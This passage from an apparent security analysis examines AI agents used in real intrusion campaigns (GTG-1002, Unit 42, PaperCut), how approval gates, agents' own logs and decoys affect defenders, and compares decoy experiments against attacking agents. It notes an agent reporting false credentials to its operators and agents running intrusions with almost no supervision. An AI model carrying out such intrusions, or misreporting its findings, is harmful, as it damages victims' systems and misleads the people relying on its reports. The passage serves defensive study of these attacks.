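The wait for approval could be much longer than the review. If 30 write-ups arrived together and one operator spent ten minutes on each, the last would wait nearly five hours for its review to begin. Anthropic hasn't said how long GTG-1002's write-ups waited. In the PaperCut campaign, the operator let days pass between first access and full control for some victims. That is the best evidence that a busy operator gives defenders time, but only defenders who had noticed the break-in could use that time.

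Operations without a human approval before the break-in don't give defenders even that short pause. Anthropic reports that a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Unit 42 describes another attacker whose agents took less than ten hours to do work that would normally take human teams about two weeks. A security team that needs eight hours to respond would be too late in the first case and have little time to spare in the second.

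### The agent's reports and records

At an approval gate, the operator knows the target mainly through the agent's write-up. Checking it for errors, such as the false credentials Claude reported to GTG-1002's operators, takes time. Trying bad credentials can also leave records of failed logins on the victim's systems, where a defender may notice them.

Defenders can't count on such errors for long. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite security bug reports, which in 2025 included a flood of reports made up by AI. By April 2026, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was receiving more reports of confirmed weaknesses than before AI tools became common.

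The agent's records may help investigators for longer. GTG-1002's agents documented their work throughout, and similar records have given investigators detailed evidence in other cases.

In the campaign that Unit 42 described in July 2026, the agent started a file server in its home directory and accidentally exposed its session logs and configuration. From these files, researchers learned which tools the actor used, how several AI systems worked together, and some details about the targets. In another case, the security firm OpenAnalysis examined a compromised machine on which attackers had installed Claude and Codex. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the firm recovered prompts, records of tool use, and files from the attacks.

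The operator in Unit 42's case had sent one instruction and left, so the agent didn't create those logs to get a person's approval. Agents need records to continue their work, and an operation with fewer approval steps can leave just as many records. Investigators usually get them too late to prevent the theft, but the records can show what a person approved, which evidence from the victim's network can't.

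### Whether decoys waste the attacker's time

Decoys are fake files, credentials or services that a defender plants for an intruder to find. Defenders could use them to exploit sparse supervision, because an attacker's agent may pursue a decoy for hours before anyone checks its work. The operator could then waste time on a false finding at the next approval.

Four experiments measured how well decoys stop agents. *Perry* (2025) tested an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet against three arrangements of decoys. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested eight agents on a web application that had a real weakness and, beside it, a decoy that adapts its responses. Ghifiardi used a small model and separated the effect of decoys from the effect of fixing the weakness. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested seven models in a cloud environment with standard decoys, then added nine more kinds of deception.

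| Experiment | Attacks that succeeded without the tested decoys | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Perry* | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 in each arrangement |
| *AgentTrap* | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Ghifiardi, weakness already fixed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tracebit, all nine kinds together | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |

The difference in *Perry* between two successes and none could easily be chance, but the attacker did spend about 90% of its commands on decoys. Ghifiardi's comparison is the most useful for deciding what to do first. The model stole the records in all 20 runs while the weakness was open and in none once it was fixed, with or without a decoy. In an earlier test with the weakness open, a different model ignored the decoys and reached the records in six requests.

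Tracebit's results show that decoys can also work while real weaknesses remain. But Tracebit sells decoys, and it left out runs that ended because a model refused, a provider blocked the model or something broke. It also found stronger models harder to deceive. OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all the deception in place, while four of the other models never did.

With decoys, Astra worked for an average of 81 minutes instead of 9, and the model bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77 a run. Tracebit acknowledges that a well-funded attacker could afford the extra $16 and run other agents in the meantime. The delay gives defenders more time than a ten-minute approval would, if touching a decoy also raises an alarm. In *Honeyval* (2026), honeypots that used a language model to reply kept agents occupied about 2.6 times longer than simpler ones.

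None of these experiments included a person approving the agent's next step, so the effect on human review is unknown. If half the write-ups at an approval gate described decoys, the operator would need twice as much review time for each real finding. But the operator might recognise a fake that had fooled the agent, and then the gate would help the attacker.

Decoys have a stronger record at detecting attackers. In Ghifiardi's main study, the attacking agent used a planted credential in 19 of 20 runs, and the defence automatically cut it off. At that rate, triggering a decoy would be 1,000 times as likely in an attack as in a legitimate session only if fewer than one legitimate session in 1,000 triggered one.

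Legitimate agents may also trigger decoys. Ghifiardi ran three further trials, each with a legitimate agent driven by a small model. In one, the agent had the correct credential but chose the decoy, and the defence cut it off. A company that lets agents use its systems should therefore respond to a decoy alert with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute block in this experiment.

### When attackers remove the gates

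The 2026 cases don't suggest that operations with fewer human approvals are harder to notice, as they should be if approvals were what exposed attackers. The PaperCut campaign and the fully automated attack that Google announced in November gave defenders fewer pauses to notice but far more activity.

In the known cases, the attackers' volume of activity and mistakes exposed them more clearly than any pause for approval did, though quieter operations may have escaped detection. Nobody appears to have been supervising the agent in Unit 42's case when it put its operator's files on the internet.
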